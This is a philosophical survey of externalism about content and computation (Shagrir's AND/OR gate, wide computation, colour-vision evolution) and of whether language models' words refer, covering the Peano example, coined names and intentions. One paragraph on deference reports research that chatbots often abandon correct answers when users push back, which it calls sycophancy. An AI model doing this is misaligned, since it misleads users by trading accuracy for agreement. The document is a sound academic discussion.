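Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether wide content causes behaviour with whether it explains it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mosquito bite causes a swelling. As with Davidson's sunburn, a mark counts as a mosquito bite only because of what caused it. If someone injected the same chemicals with a needle, the skin would swell in the same way. It is natural to say that the chemicals themselves cause the swelling, but "a mosquito bit me" is still a good explanation, because we learn from it how the chemicals got there and that closing the window would have prevented the swelling.

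*Dretske and the causality of reasons* traces some of the confusion to Dretske's word "cause", which covers both what Dutch calls an *oorzaak* (a cause) and a *reden* (a reason). On a causal process theory, the fact that Oscar's desire is about water is not an *oorzaak* of his reaching. On a difference-making theory, whether it is one depends on the alternative, since it makes a difference that he wanted water rather than nothing, but not that he wanted water rather than XYZ. On either theory, the desire can explain why he reached, as Jackson and Pettit argue, and can help explain why he is disposed to reach in such situations, as Dretske argues.

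Suppose content explains behavior only in Dretske's way, by explaining why a system was built or trained as it was, and never what it does next. Someone who knew Oscar's program and the signals from his eyes could then predict his hand's movement without knowing what his thoughts are about. An engineer who copied the program would get the same movement without reproducing Oscar's childhood. We could still explain why the copy reaches for glasses by going back through the engineer to Oscar and the water he drank as a baby. No such explanation exists for Swampman, who reaches in the same way.

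Content would still be useful for predicting when a system will fail. A system keeps the dispositions that suited the surroundings in which it learned, so Oscar would reach for a glass of clear poison on a planet where glasses are filled with it, much as the machine goes on accepting a coin that has lost its value. But Oscar, unlike the machine, is still learning. If the drink makes him ill and he survives, he will be slower to reach for the next glass. When a system keeps learning, the training that explains its behavior can therefore include recent events.

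## A circuit that computes AND or OR: whether computation depends on surroundings

The argument from duplicates rests on the premise that the same computation can run in two different environments. This seems obvious for Oscar and Twin Oscar, who are alike inside. But if one physical state can realise several formal computations, as Harbecke and Shagrir hold, a system's internal makeup may not determine which computation it runs. Its surroundings might then determine it, and duplicates in different surroundings could run different computations.

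### One device and two groupings

In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), Oron Shagrir describes an electronic device to which we can assign two different computations. Its main part has two inputs and one output, each carrying between 0 and 10 volts. A voltage counts as low below 2.5 volts, medium between 2.5 and 5, and high above 5. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

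To treat the device as a logic gate, we have to sort the three levels into two symbols, 0 and 1. Low has to be 0 and high has to be 1, but medium could be either.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Low and medium count as 0 | Medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low | Medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
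| Medium | Low | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium | High | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High | Medium | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If medium counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If medium counts as 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the gate computes OR. Shagrir's full device has a second gate. When medium counts as 0, the two gates together add two binary digits, with the AND gate giving the carry and the second gate giving the units. When medium counts as 1, both gates compute OR and the device doesn't add.

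Chalmers ruled out Searle's wall by requiring a computation's rules to hold reliably, even for states the system never enters. Both readings of the device meet this requirement, because each holds for every possible pair of inputs. The device shows only that some systems implement more than one computation, which is a much weaker claim than Searle's. If almost everything implemented every computation, the thesis that the right computation suffices for a mind would risk becoming trivial, as Shagrir points out in *Computation, implementation, cognition*.

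Shagrir thinks this is more likely in complex systems, which have more values to group in different ways. But regrouping voltages has limits. A component that reverses its input turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If medium counts as 0, a medium input must produce a high output, and if medium counts as 1, it must produce a low output. No component can do both. If a component reverses its input under one grouping, then under the other it will either always give the same output or follow no consistent rule. So a large circuit that relies on reversal is unlikely to compute something equally interesting under both groupings. A brain might still run two interesting computations at once if they used different physical properties. Shagrir suggests that a set of gates could implement one structure in its voltages and another in its temperatures.

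### What settles which function it computes

Suppose we put the device in a paper-cutting machine that has two buttons, so that the operator has to keep both hands away from the blade. Each button sends a high voltage when pressed and a low or medium voltage otherwise, and the blade falls only if the output is high. Here the device seems to compute AND. We then move the device to a bus, where it connects two bell buttons to a bell. Each of these buttons sends a medium or high voltage when pressed and a low voltage otherwise, and the bell rings if the output is medium or high. Now the device seems to compute OR.

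Shagrir thinks that what settles this is the content of the device's states. He applies the same reasoning to minds:

1. A system can implement several formal structures at once.
2. A theory of a cognitive capacity classifies a system by only one of these, the structure that underlies the task in question.
3. So the structures a system implements don't by themselves settle which computation it performs.
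4. The content of its states at least partly settles this.

His reason for step 2 is that brains differ in their details. One of Mary's neurons might have three stable levels where the corresponding neuron in Paul has two, so her visual system implements a structure that his doesn't. Vision scientists would still explain depth perception the same way in both people. If they had to include every structure a brain implements, they might never be able to generalise from one person to another.

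He reaches step 4 by elimination. Mary's neurons can't determine which structure is relevant, because they implement all of them. The mechanisms that turn light into nerve signals can't determine it either, because replacing them with others that deliver the same signals wouldn't change the computation. That leaves conscious experience and the things in the environment that vary with her brain states, both of which philosophers usually associate with content. Mark Sprevak also appeals to what a system's states represent.

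However, Shagrir doesn't think every difference in content makes a difference to computation. Suppose a neuron fires at 0–5 millivolts when there is a green object in front of the eyes and at 5–10 when there is a red one. This gives us a reason to divide its activity at 5 millivolts. If the lower range had gone with round objects and the higher with rectangular ones, we would have divided it at the same place, and the computation would have been the same. The computation depends on which levels of activity go with the same class of objects, whatever that class is. Egan was therefore right that Davies's visex and audex compute the same function if their activity divides in the same way. But if 0–5 millivolts goes with one kind of light in the visex and with two different kinds of sound in the audex, the two components compute different functions even though they are identical.

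The paper cutter suggests a simpler answer: the blade and the buttons determine whether the circuit computes AND or OR, and nothing has to represent anything. Gualtiero Piccinini appeals to a component's causal relations with what immediately surrounds it in a system that has functions, and Thomas Bontly also relies on functions. Shagrir discusses this objection to his argument in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), under the title "Externalism Without Content". In *On Egan's Conception of Computation* he replies that the same ambiguity could arise for the whole system, including its inputs and outputs, and that some defenders of functions have therefore appealed to the wider environment. On their view, computation still depends on surroundings but not on content.

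The other possibility is to leave out the labels AND and OR. The device has a finer structure, given by its three voltage levels, that stays the same in the paper cutter and on the bus. In his commentary on Egan, Shagrir describes a gate whose output is high if at least one input is high, connected to a robotic arm with pressure sensors on two sides. If high voltages stand for pressure, a high output means pressure on at least one side, and we explain the arm's movement by saying that the gate computes OR. If low voltages stand for pressure, a low output means pressure on both sides, and we explain the movement by saying that the gate computes AND. Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that specifying how the gate responds to each input leaves nothing about its computation indeterminate.

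This is a good answer if the computation is just the pattern of responses. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout changes the name of the function but not which physical states lead to which. Some philosophers, including Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, deny that theories of computation should interpret the states as 0s and 1s. But Egan holds that the mathematical function belongs to the theory proper. Shagrir objects that if the theory doesn't distinguish AND from OR, the function becomes part of the gloss, along with depth and edges.

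This is less of a problem for Chalmers, who already accepts that a system implements many computations and that none of them is *the* computation it performs. Shagrir insists on a single computation because scientists need to put Mary and Paul in the same category. But scientists can do this by finding one computation that Mary and Paul share, without denying that Mary runs others. Shagrir compares the case to a piece of wood and a piece of metal at the same temperature, which a physicist might call equivalent. This comparison seems to help Chalmers, because the wood and the metal share a temperature even though they differ in other ways.

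### Computations that extend outside the body

Robert Wilson (1994), in *Wide Computationalism*, argues that some computations aren't wholly inside the thinker. He criticises the argument that cognitive psychologists classify only states that physical duplicates would share, because they classify mental states only as computational states, and a person's computational states supervene on the person's internal physical properties. Egan had defended the supervenience claim by arguing that molecular duplicates are bound to be computational duplicates, because a computation is just a pattern of physical changes that we can map onto operations on symbols. Wilson replies that some of these physical changes could take place outside the person.

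Wilson's simplest example is multiplication with pencil and paper. To multiply 37 by 24, you might write 148, which is 37 × 4, then 740, which is 37 × 20, and add them to get 888. The paper stores symbols that you use later, as a computer's memory does. So Wilson thinks you and the paper together make up the system that does the multiplication.

Wilson also discusses Randy Gallistel's research on how ants and bees find their way. An ant can estimate where its nest is by dead reckoning, keeping track of its speed and direction as it walks. If it goes 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, it is 50 metres from the nest. The inputs to the computation are the ant's speed, its heading relative to the sun, and the sun's compass direction, which the ant works out from a sighting of the sun and an internal clock. Wilson argues that this process begins outside the ant, and that Gallistel's explanation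 depends on a match between the geometry of the ant's surroundings and the operations in its brain.

Segal accepts that a computation could extend outside a creature, but he denies that this happens in practice. He thinks the largest integrated computing system we find is the whole creature. On this view, the ant's computation begins with the signals from its eyes and legs, and the sun is only one of their causes. Wilson acknowledges that some of Gallistel's remarks support this interpretation, since Gallistel says he wants to understand learning as something neurons do. But an animal must correct its internal map from time to time by checking its position against things around it. Wilson thinks a theory that treats these checks as part of the computation is more unified than one that explains them in some other way.

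A defender of Segal could treat the checks as further inputs. The sun's movement can be described precisely in mathematics, but so can a planet's, and we don't usually say that planets compute their orbits. Wilson replies that a wide system implements a program that is physically stored in the environment and interacts causally with the thinker. This is plausible for the paper, which holds symbols that the person writes down and rereads, but less plausible for the sun, which stores nothing for the ant. Pencil-and-paper multiplication is therefore a better example of wide computation than dead reckoning, although Segal could reply that the person is just using a tool.

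In 1998 Andy Clark and Chalmers defended a similar claim about minds, the extended mind thesis. So Chalmers can hold that the right computation is enough for a mind without holding that the computation must happen inside the skull.

### Identifying computations by their contents

Even if a computation takes place entirely inside someone's head, what kind of computation it is may depend on things outside. Wilson (2004) calls this taxonomic externalism and distinguishes it from locational externalism, on which the computation itself takes place partly outside the head. Christopher Peacocke and Michael Rescorla defend a taxonomic version, on which we can identify the states of a computation by their wide contents.

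On the usual view, a rule might require a system to write symbol 45 whenever symbols 17 and 32 are in its memory, whatever those symbols mean. Under a rule of the kind Peacocke and Rescorla have in mind, a visual system might instead represent a patch of surface as bulging outwards whenever it represents light as coming from above and the patch as brighter at the top than at the bottom. This rule can be just as precise and mechanical, and it can apply to systems made of different materials, but only if their states represent light and surfaces.

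Burge, who read Marr this way, thinks much of psychology works like this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his criticism, everyone agrees that psychologists need to describe both the neurons and what people's states represent, but Burge doubts that they need a purely formal description in between that mentions neither.

Identifying a symbol partly by its content doesn't automatically make a computation wide. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Computational Theory of Mind*, Fodor's early work suggests that a mental symbol could refer to H₂O or to XYZ but would have the same narrow content either way. Oscar and Twin Oscar could then share both the symbol and the computation. Rescorla and Peacocke deny this because they think the relevant contents are wide.

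Andrew Richmond's *Computational Externalism* (2024) describes Peacocke's two main reasons for distinguishing computations by content. Computations over different representations explain different facts, and they imply different things about what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if the object in front of a creature had been closer, the visex would have been in a different state, but the audex would not. Peacocke also accused the formal view of inconsistency. Egan's *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* responds that psychologists can describe what they want to explain in terms of wide content while using narrow criteria to identify the states that explain it.

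Much of this disagreement is about classification. Both sides can agree that the visex and the audex go through the same physical changes, that these changes fit the same formal rules, and that the two have different contents. But the classification matters to anyone who claims that computation suffices for a mind, because they have to say which properties of a system a copy must preserve.

### A new cornea and a new kind of cone

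Richmond thinks debates like the one between Peacocke and Egan concern how to classify a computational structure we have already found. He is more interested in what makes some parts of a brain's causal structure belong to its computational structure. He counts only four philosophers, including Shagrir and Bontly, who had argued that this depends on the environment. Most of them used invented examples, and he wants one from neuroscience.

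Richmond's introductory example is a toy animal with two light-sensitive cells. Cell A responds to light with a wavelength of about 400 nanometres, and cell B responds to infrared light of about 900 nanometres. A excites an output cell and B inhibits it, and the output cell fires if its total input is above zero. The animal's cornea blocks infrared light, so B is never active and has no effect on what the animal does. Richmond finds it plausible that the output cell computes f(A), where f gives 1 for an input above zero and 0 otherwise.

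Suppose the animal evolves a cornea that lets infrared light through. The output cell now seems to compute f(A/2 − B), although the connections among the cells haven't changed. If A's activity is 10 and B's is 0, the total is 5 and the cell fires, but if B's activity rises to 6, the total is −1 and it doesn't. Chalmers could reply that the circuit was computing f(A/2 − B) all along, since his account covers inputs that a system never receives. Richmond doesn't rely on the toy case, because we don't know what scientists would want to explain about such an animal.

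The real case is colour vision. Humans and the other Old World primates are trichromats, meaning we can match any colour with a mixture of three lights. Dichromats need only two. We have three kinds of cone cells, S, M and L, which respond most to short, medium and long wavelengths, and the circuits behind them compare their responses. One circuit computes a weighted difference, L − M. Our ancestors were dichromats with only S and M cones, so they had no L response to compare with M.

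Richmond argues that when a mutation produced the L cone, these primates gained a new dimension of colour vision without any relevant change in the circuits behind the cones. Part of his evidence comes from experiments that repeated this step. Jacobs and colleagues gave mice a gene for a new long-wavelength pigment, and females with both the old and new versions could distinguish colours that other mice could not. Some researchers think these mice were responding to differences in texture or illumination. Mancuso and colleagues used a virus to add a pigment gene to the retinas of adult male squirrel monkeys, which are normally dichromats. The monkeys became trichromats about as soon as enough of their cones produced the pigment, and most researchers think this was too quick for new wiring to be the cause.

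One explanation of how the old circuits could do this starts with cells that compare the cone at the centre of a small patch of the retina with the cones around it. If all of these are M cones, the comparison detects differences in brightness, which helps with seeing shapes. If the centre cone is instead an L cone and the surrounding cones are half L and half M, subtracting the surround from the centre gives L − (½L + ½M) = ½(L − M), so the same wiring compares L with M. Others have proposed that the circuit originally compared M with S and then split into two comparisons, M − (S + L) and L − (S + M). In both accounts, the computation changes although the wiring doesn't.

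An obvious objection is that the animal has changed inside, because it has a new kind of cone. Richmond replies that a new cone isn't enough to change the computation. Many women have four or even five kinds of cone connected to their colour vision, but they seem to perform the same computations as everyone else. Whether any of them see an extra dimension of colour is controversial. He thinks the difference between the old and new primates is best explained by what they can do in their surroundings, such as whether they can distinguish lights that looked the same to the old ones. He doubts that internal facts alone could explain why this new cone changes the computation and others don't.

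Chalmers could again say that the circuit's rules stayed the same and only its inputs changed. The dichromats would then have been subtracting one set of M responses from another all along. Richmond allows that this is possible but knows of no work on dichromats that describes them that way. If he is right, "computational structure" in neuroscience means something narrower than the causal pattern Chalmers has in mind, because it leaves out whatever doesn't help explain the animal's abilities.

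Richmond applies the same idea to artificial neural networks. Engineers can inspect every node and weight in a network and still find its behaviour hard to explain. He thinks this is because the network's computational structure also depends on its environment, including its training data and the data it will process in use. On his view, to show that a language model uses a model of the world, we would have to examine its internal vectors and also show how they relate to the tasks it performs. John Morrison has suggested that part of the evidence might be how quickly a network adapts to related tasks with different data.

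A simpler explanation is that networks are hard to understand because they are large. Richmond mentions the worm *C. elegans*, whose behaviour we still can't explain from a detailed map of its neurons, even though its nervous system is tiny. But that map leaves out things like the strength of the connections, which engineers know for their networks. The worm shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough, but not that the missing information is outside the worm.

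### Whether Oscar and Twin Oscar run the same computation

These views have different consequences for the twins, even though most of them make computation depend on surroundings in some way.

| View | Do the twins run the same computation? | Does computation fix what they think about? |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers: the causal pattern inside | Yes | No |
| Shagrir: content selects one of the structures inside | Yes, if their contents line up | No |
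| Wilson: some computations have outside parts | Probably, if the two liquids play the same formal role | No |
| Peacocke and Rescorla: wide content identifies the states | No | Yes |

Shagrir argues that content affects computation, so it may be surprising that on his view Oscar and Twin Oscar perform the same computation. The brain states that go with H₂O in Oscar go with XYZ in Twin Oscar, so the twins' contents divide the same states in the same way. On his view, computation therefore depends on content but does not determine it.

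Richmond isn't in the table because he leaves open how the environment matters. If only a system's current environment counts, moving the system could change its computation. But he finds it more plausible that every environment relevant to cognitive science counts, because neuroscientists want one theory that predicts an animal's response to any stimulus. In that case, a system keeps its computation wherever it goes, and physical duplicates run the same computation, even though we have to mention the environment to say which one it is. He accepts that his primates don't refute the claim that computation supervenes on what is inside an animal, since the old and new primates differ in their cones. The argument from duplicates needs that claim, though he thinks it isn't the one that matters for neuroscience.

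Only Peacocke and Rescorla's view clearly blocks the argument. If they are right, Oscar's computation is defined over representations of water and Twin Oscar's over representations of XYZ. The two would then run different computations, and computation would fix content.

However, copying a program would then not be enough to copy a computation. Suppose engineers reproduce the causal pattern of Oscar's brain in a machine and send the machine to Twin Earth. At first it might still have thoughts about water, as Boghossian's traveller did. If its thoughts eventually came to be about XYZ, it would be running a different computation, even though no one had changed its program. The machine would keep its formal rules, much as the AND/OR device keeps its voltage levels when we move it from the paper cutter to the bus.

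On this view, if Swampman's states have no contents, he doesn't run the computation that Davidson ran, so he isn't a counterexample to the thesis that running the right computation is enough for a mind. But Chalmers's argument for the thesis relies on causal topology, which Swampman shares with Davidson. If Swampman lacks a mind, that argument fails even if the two run different computations.

Peacocke and Rescorla's view also makes it harder to use computation to explain where content comes from. If a system's states must already be about water for it to run Oscar's computation, running that computation can't be what makes them about water. Their content must come from something else, perhaps the system's history or its connections with lakes and other speakers. Anyone who includes meaning in the definition of computation, which Chalmers does not, needs a theory of content before they can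 say which machines run which computations.

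## The name "Peano" in a language model's output: reference through other speakers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Engineers can read every number in such a program, so we can be much surer which formal operations it carries out than we can with a brain. But a model that has learned only from text has never come across a lake, an elm or a person. If its words are about anything, it must be because of the people who wrote the text.

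### A typewriter and an undersea cable

Putnam considered a machine like this in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). The machine converses so well that nobody can tell it from a person, but its only connection with the outside world is an electric typewriter. It can chat about apples but can't recognise one. Putnam denied that it refers to apples. He allowed that it has some causal link with them through its programmers, who had seen apples, but he thought this link far too weak for reference, because the machine would go on discussing apples as before if they all disappeared.

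The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told a similar story in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English, but is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, taps the cable and listens for a long time. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages the small talk, but then the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller think it would have no idea what to suggest. They conclude that a system that learns only from linguistic form, such as marks and sounds, can't learn meaning, which connects form to something outside language.

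Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, partly because they have learned from far more than two people's messages. This doesn't settle whether their words refer to anything, because Putnam denied that his machine refers even though it passes every conversational test.

The dispute involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the words in a model's output refer to things, whether the model itself refers to things by producing those words, and whether the model has beliefs about those things. The answers can differ. The name at the top of a bank's form letter refers to the customer, but the printer doesn't refer to anyone and has no beliefs about her.

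### Luke's only belief about Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* concerns the words. Their main example is a student called Luke, who had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he read a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The article is wrong, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. Luke then texts the claim to a friend. The argument goes like this:

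1. Luke's message is false, and it is false about Peano. So his word "Peano" refers to Peano.
2. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is false, and it fits Gödel instead. So people can refer to someone without having true beliefs about him, having met him or being able to tell him from others.
3. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
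4. A model trained on the same article gets the word from the same community.
5. So if the model counts as part of that community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.

Even Luke's belief that Peano went by that name when he was alive could be false, since historians might have renamed him later. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand wouldn't refer to Peano, because they didn't get the marks from anyone who used his name.

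Mandelkern and Linzen's argument doesn't quite contradict Bender and Koller, who asked whether a system could learn what words mean. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the system's words refer to things it may know nothing about.

They leave open whether a model is part of the community, but they think it looks more like Luke than like the ants, because it uses language in ordinary ways. A member of the community may also have to draw some of the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but language models are best at connecting words with other words.

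The speaker's intentions raise a harder question. Luke's case shows that "Peano" doesn't refer to whoever fits the description he has in mind, but perhaps he must at least intend to use the name for whoever the community uses it for. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this intention can't require an explicit thought, since children use names without any idea of a linguistic community. They leave open whether a model could have an implicit intention of this kind, and warn against expecting more of models than of children.

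They also accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could make the reference of some of its words indeterminate. A model trained on British and American newspapers from 1950, for example, would have learned two uses of "billion".

### H₂O or oxygen

Gary Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history doesn't in general explain its reference. He relies on the idea that explanations answer questions of the form "why this rather than that?" Paresis, for example, develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis and in no one else. If John had untreated syphilis and José didn't, that difference explains why John rather than José developed paresis, but not why John developed it rather than another untreated patient.

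The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since only H₂O was around when people used it. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen. Ostertag considers whether chemists' use of the word could explain this, since they might apply "water" only to pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also ask for glasses of water, and how pure a sample must be for them to call it water depends on the experiment. To say which of their uses count, we would have to mention what speakers believe or intend, which the simple appeal to history was supposed to avoid.

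Putnam's account of samples rules out oxygen, because the speaker says "this *liquid* is called water" and the oxygen in the glass isn't a liquid. But that account relies on what the speaker has in mind, so Ostertag seems right that history alone can't initially establish a word's reference. Mandelkern and Linzen need only claim that a new user can take over a reference that other people have already established. Whatever made "water" refer to H₂O rather than oxygen happened long before Luke or any language model existed.

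Ostertag's other objection relies on Kripke's requirement that a speaker who takes over a name intend to keep its reference. Ostertag accepts that a model's output could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either is true.

### Words that aren't names

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to externalism itself. They grant that a causal history might connect "Peano" to a man, but ask what the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead back to, if not concepts in people's minds. The reference of "here" depends on where the speaker is, which is unclear for a language model, and the reference of "us" and "them" depends on whom the speaker has in mind.

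This limits how far the Peano argument extends but doesn't refute it. Some externalists would also dispute the point about "democracy". Burge's argument about arthritis applies to abstract nouns because it depends on how a community uses a word, not on a causal chain to an object.

Baggio and Murphy make the more radical claim that words never refer, and only people do. Luke's message and the ants' trail contain exactly the same marks, but only Luke's message makes us suspect that a person was trying to tell us something. On this view, neither a model's words nor Luke's refer.

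Baggio and Murphy still want to check a chatbot's claims. If the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" meant nothing until somebody interpreted it, a chatbot's biography of Peano would contain errors only relative to its readers' interpretations. They therefore suggest that a model's text can be *about* Peano without referring to him, because it has the subject matter it would have if a person had written it. This is close to what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted to establish, although the two pairs disagree about what makes a person's sentence about Peano. Baggio and Murphy think we judge Luke's message false by the model of the world in our own heads. But if the friend who gets the message has read the same article and knows nothing else about Peano, both Luke and the friend have a picture that fits Gödel, and they still seem to be wrong about Peano.

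### Bats and rackets

Many philosophers follow Paul Grice in explaining what words mean by what speakers intend to communicate. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that this leaves us with three claims that can't all be true:

- The text that chatbots produce is meaningful.
- Text is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions.
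- Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the first claim. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes something stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment, so they naturally take her to mean that kind of bat. Yet what she said seems false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a speaker's intentions help determine what her words mean. They think this holds for every word, since any string of marks could belong to indefinitely many possible languages and something about the speaker has to connect it to one of them. The intention can be implicit, so Sita doesn't have to think about her words.

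Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a language model could settle what its words are about. A model first breaks text into short pieces called tokens and assigns each one a vector, which is a list of numbers. They say "bat" gets the same vector whatever it means, so nothing inside the model settles which kind of bat its output is about.

This is true only of the first step. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain that older systems did give each word a single fixed vector, so "bank" had the same one for rivers and for money. Current models use a design called the transformer, which revises the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer includes a step called attention, which in simplified form works like this:

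new vector for word i = xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here xᵢ is the word's current vector, vⱼ is what word j contributes, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that word i gives to word j. Suppose vectors contained only two numbers, the first high for animals and the second high for sports. "Bat" starts as (1, 1). If "furry" contributes (2, 0) with a weight of ½, "bat" becomes (2, 1) in "furry bat". If "baseball" contributes (0, 2) with the same weight, "bat" becomes (1, 2) in "baseball bat". Real vectors are much longer and usually harder to interpret, but they vary with context in the same way.

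In the models behind most chatbots, a word's vector can depend only on that word and the words before it. If a text begins "A bat is stuck in the window", the later words therefore can't make the vector for "bat" favour either meaning, although a human reader couldn't tell which kind of bat it was either. In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". They hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means here. This example is worse for their claim, because the internal state from which the model produces "bat" already depends on the words "mammals" and "fly" in the question.

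Stone and Stojnić reject the second of the three claims. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake. She has used the word "bat" without intending to, so intentions don't determine which word a person uses. Psychologists explain such slips by a largely unconscious process that selects an item from the speaker's mental vocabulary. Stone and Stojnić think this selection determines which word she uses. Their view also explains Sita's remark, because she selected the word for the animal.

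English has two words spelled "racket", one with roots in Arabic and one that imitates a noise. Training pushes a model's vectors for "racket" in different directions depending on the words around it, such as "tennis" and "serve". If a model separates the two words, its output can inherit the history of one and not the other without any intention. Researchers can test whether a particular model separates them.

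Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that the same design can process proteins or brain scans, and that nothing in the vectors shows that they encode language. But an externalist wouldn't expect to find what a word refers to by looking inside its user. Nothing in Oscar's brain shows that his lakes contain H₂O. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the question of how the vectors themselves could be about anything, which is a better question for externalists. But it concerns the model's internal states, not the words it produces.

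### Whether a model defers

Accounts of what ties Bert's word "arthritis" to his community have different implications for a language model. If the tie is an intention, the answer depends on whether models have intentions. Training does make a model conform to other people's usage, because it adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error whenever a prediction differs from what someone wrote. But conforming doesn't require intending to conform. Bender and Koller's octopus learned to match the islanders' usage without intending to talk about anything they talked about.

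If the tie is a disposition to accept correction, chatbots may accept it too readily. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that many chatbots abandon correct answers when users challenge them, a tendency called sycophancy. Bert accepts his doctor's correction, but a sycophantic chatbot that had described arthritis correctly might accept Bert's mistaken one. Its disposition would then tie the word "arthritis" to whoever was using the chatbot rather than to doctors.

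If a causal connection is enough for reference, as Cappelen and Deutsch think, a language model easily qualifies as using the name "Peano" to refer. It also qualifies if a word keeps its reference unless a new user does something to change it. Cappelen and Dever defend a causal view of this kind in their book on AI. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it, a name in a system's output can refer to the dominant causal source of the information the system received with the name in training.

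Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the dominant source of a model's information is a famous boxer, a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. Cappelen and Dever could reply that information the system receives after training also counts, and most of the information about this customer comes from the bank's records. Luke is a harder case for them because his only information is that someone proved a theorem, and the source of that information seems to be Gödel. Taken literally, the principle would make Luke's word "Peano" refer to Gödel. They could say that the article's author was writing about Peano, though inaccurately, but then the history of the name explains the reference and the information isn't needed.

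Human speakers could also defer to models. *Technohybridism* (2026) asks whether a community's meanings change once models' outputs become part of its usage. If people pick up words from chatbots, a chatbot's mistakes could in time become correct usage. Models trained on the resulting text would then inherit the new meanings.

### Names that a model makes up

A name that a model invents has no earlier users to inherit its reference from. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use such names to test the idea that language models, like libraries and printing presses, only pass on what people have written. If so, a model's words refer *derivatively*, as the words in a photocopy do. A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the machine and was copied by accident.

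Most sentences a language model produces are new, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that this alone doesn't stop the names in them from referring. Suppose a simple program swaps names in existing sentences and turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, because the name and the rest of the sentence both come from text that people wrote. How a program combines words also matters. If it picks them at random and happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word may refer, but they don't form a meaningful sentence. Lederman and Mahowald think a language model is different because it is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

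Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts about them under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although people have presumably never used it for him. In a harder version, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. Lederman and Mahowald ask what would follow if models can do this, but they don't systematically test how well models do it.

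The reference of a coined name might still come from people, and they consider four possibilities:

- It could come from the people who rated the model's answers in training. But they expect that models without this training could also coin names.
- It could come from the developers. But one team might have built the same model to estimate how probable sentences are, and the coined name would seem to refer just as well.
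- It could come from the user who asked for the name. But a random process might have generated the same request by chance.
- It could come from the reader. But readers could make equally good sense of marks that the wind had made in the sand, and those marks don't refer.

They think the last possibility is the most promising, but they don't accept it. A simpler explanation of the name would be that the model *intends* it to refer to Robespierre.

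They don't discuss whether the surrounding text could supply the reference. People can introduce a name by a description, as journalists and police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. The text about Marion Starlight contains expressions with long histories, such as "the French Revolution", and these could pick out one man without help from the model's intentions. But the text also credits Marion Starlight with a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate, and the best-known such pamphlet is by the Abbé Sieyès. If the name still refers to Robespierre, that might be because most of the descriptions fit him, or because training had connected the model's state when it produced them with his name. The second explanation makes the model's internal states matter, though not necessarily as intentions.

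### Whether the model has beliefs about Peano

Lederman and Mahowald take coined names as evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. They rely on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by assuming that it has them and is rational. Anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should then become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs. According to Stone and Stojnić, Cappelen and Dever have recently gone further and claimed that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, on a par with people. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what communicative intentions would be in a system optimised to produce text that people rate highly.

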